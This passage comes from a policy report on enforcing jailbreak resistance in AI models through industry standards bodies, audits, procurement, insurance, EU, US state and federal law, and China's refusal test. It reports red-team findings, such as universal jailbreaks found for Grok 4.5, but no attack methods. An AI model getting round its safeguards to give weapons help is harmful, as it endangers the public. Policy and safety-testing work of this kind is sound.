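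The AI companies based their plan on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. No such law requires AI companies to join the proposed body, and the companies have not said what powers it would have. They originally wanted federal oversight, but the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

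The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, according to Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. If SpaceXAI also stayed out, the body would start with Google and the two companies that did best in FAR.AI's tests.

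President Trump signed a White House accord on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

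In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, and each company sets its own standards. If SpaceXAI's standard required safeguards to stop only plain requests for weapon instructions, an auditor could truthfully report that the company met it even if published jailbreaks still worked on Grok.

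The audits would be more useful if every auditor ran the same attacks on every company's model. The planned standards body could specify those attacks when it certifies auditors and add new ones as outsiders report them, but no plan to do this is public.

### Buyers and insurers

No government or large corporate buyer is publicly known to require models to pass a jailbreak test. The US government does attach other conditions to its purchases. For example, a July 2025 executive order barred agencies from buying language models that don't meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

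When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands to relax its limits on military use, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, labeled the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. That dispute was about what the military itself may do with the model, such as running autonomous weapons, so it provides little evidence about the Pentagon's view of jailbreaks. But the department also signed an agreement with SpaceX, whose models have been among the easiest to jailbreak, so resistance to jailbreaks was probably not a condition of that agreement.

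Purchasing rules could influence SpaceXAI because it wants government contracts. Governments also have more reason than most corporate customers to care about misuse, because they have to deal with attacks on the public. A government could require the public version of any model it buys to meet something like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, and refuse to renew a contract if the developer leaves a confirmed jailbreak unfixed. These rules wouldn't affect DeepSeek, which doesn't depend on Western government contracts.

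Insurers could make similar demands. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1, which calls for adversarial testing and includes safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. But its natural customers are businesses that build agents on other companies' models, so it has little influence over the developers of those models. Premiums would also probably understate the danger, because insurers set prices by the claims they expect to pay, and victims of an attack would struggle to trace the attacker's help to a particular model.

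### The European Union

The most direct legal requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to reduce the large-scale risks they find. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show compliance. The Code also requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but does not define a sufficient level of robustness.

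In 2025, xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, which contains this promise. A year later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in four of the five domains it tested. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, just after FAR.AI published its findings. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission treated a result like Grok's as a violation, the Code's vague wording would begin to set a minimum standard in practice.

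The Act also applies to companies that haven't signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover the most capable ones, so DeepSeek would have to comply if it offered such a model in the EU. The Commission can order a model off the market, but the order wouldn't affect copies people already have.

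The Code normally requires signatories to let independent evaluators test a model with large-scale risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give some evaluators free access and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They usually can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

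These terms are much closer to coordinated disclosure in software than those of the biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic. But companies choose which evaluators get this access, and they can delay publication longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. That exception could apply to many jailbreaks that work for biological weapons. Companies also have to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, but only after harm, such as a death, or a serious security breach. A dangerous jailbreak that nobody has misused yet would generally not count.

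### California and New York

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outsiders to assess whether the measures work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. The law doesn't require a particular test or level of resistance to jailbreaks.

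SpaceXAI is large enough to fall under these rules, but DeepSeek probably isn't, because it has trained its models with much less computing power than its American rivals. The computing threshold could also miss other strong models as training becomes more efficient.

SB 53 handles careless competitors better than Anthropic's draft severity scale does. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon just because a rival's chatbot gives the same help.

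Reported jailbreaks play a smaller part in the law. Anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and developers must do so within 15 days. For misuse, however, the term covers only harm that has already happened. A jailbreak could still matter indirectly, because developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claimed that its safeguards stopped every known jailbreak, an independent test could help prove the claim false. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies this large.

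*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. California could make the law more useful against misuse by specifying what evidence a developer needs before claiming its safeguards work.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to report critical failures of technical controls that clearly increased that risk, which might have included some jailbreaks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law,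 so these broader duties appear to be gone.

### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets no level of jailbreak resistance for commercial models. The order requires agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software flaws and may not accept jailbreak reports. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. That could deter some attackers, whichever model they use.

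The part of the order closest to safeguards is a voluntary framework under which developers work with the government before releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reported that officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies on August 4, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A company that hasn't seen the framework can't prepare for it, and outside researchers can't check whether it covers jailbreaks.

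The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to test models before release. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so government testers can now examine Grok. The developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model could do if misused, but not to measure how hard the public version is to jailbreak.

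The government has taken more coercive measures outside the order. It imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a permanent regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. As of December 4, 2026, none of the proposals had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

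| Bill | Who would test models | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest way to make a safeguard floor law, because the government could include jailbreak resistance in its safety standards. The Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, though this seems aimed more at models that act on their own than at people who misuse them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in June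 2027, they would apply from December 2028.

It is also the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican has backed it. Any of the bills could apply to SpaceXAI. The regulator would have to decide whether a jailbreak reported after release triggers a new evaluation, and that decision would determine how much disclosure contributes to the standard.

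### Antitrust and liability

Companies that want to agree on a minimum standard among themselves have to consider antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The suit could make company lawyers more cautious about any joint safety work, even though it isn't about safeguards.

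Exchanging jailbreaks should be fairly easy for companies to defend under antitrust law, because it helps each one fix its own product and doesn't limit what customers can buy. A shared minimum standard would be harder to defend. Part of its economic appeal is that customers annoyed by a strict filter can't avoid it by switching to a competitor, but a plaintiff could describe this as competitors agreeing to offer a worse product. A minimum standard set by a government would largely avoid this problem.

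Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole asked Congress in June for guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. In a May brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer legal protections. Guidance may be enough for jailbreak reports, since the Forum's members already exchange them.

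Liability is another obstacle. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024 that fear of negligence suits could stop developers from recording known risks. A negligence rule could therefore lead a careless developer to ignore jailbreak reports instead of improving its safeguards.

AI companies have disagreed publicly about how far to limit liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and an Anthropic spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism.

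A narrower protection would suit jailbreak reports better. Lawmakers could bar victims from using a report as evidence if the company acknowledged it promptly and fixed the flaw within a set time. Courts could still count an ignored report against the company. Under this rule, Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to SpaceXAI would be a legal risk for the company, which a prompt reply would have reduced.

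### Developers in China

China already has a numerical test for refusals. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. For the assessment, TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Each set must contain at least 500 questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

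Few other rules limit both kinds of error. But the listed risks are mostly about political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, and the test uses ordinary questions instead of jailbreaks. A model can pass the test and still be easy to misuse, as FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights in another country.

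Gleave thinks China and the United States could plausibly agree on common safety standards, which each country would enforce by allowing only models that met them into its market. Gleave does not think a mutual pause in development is plausible, and considers the idea of an AI race somewhat overrated, because China is largely trying not to fall behind. On September 22, 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, so there is some wider interest in common rules.

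The United States and China would have unequal leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so they have few sales there to lose, while Chinese developers have many users abroad. The EU may be better placed to start, because both American and Chinese companies want customers there and an EU law already covers these companies.

Market access works best against hosted services. For open-weight models, it would give regulators a hold only over the companies that host them.
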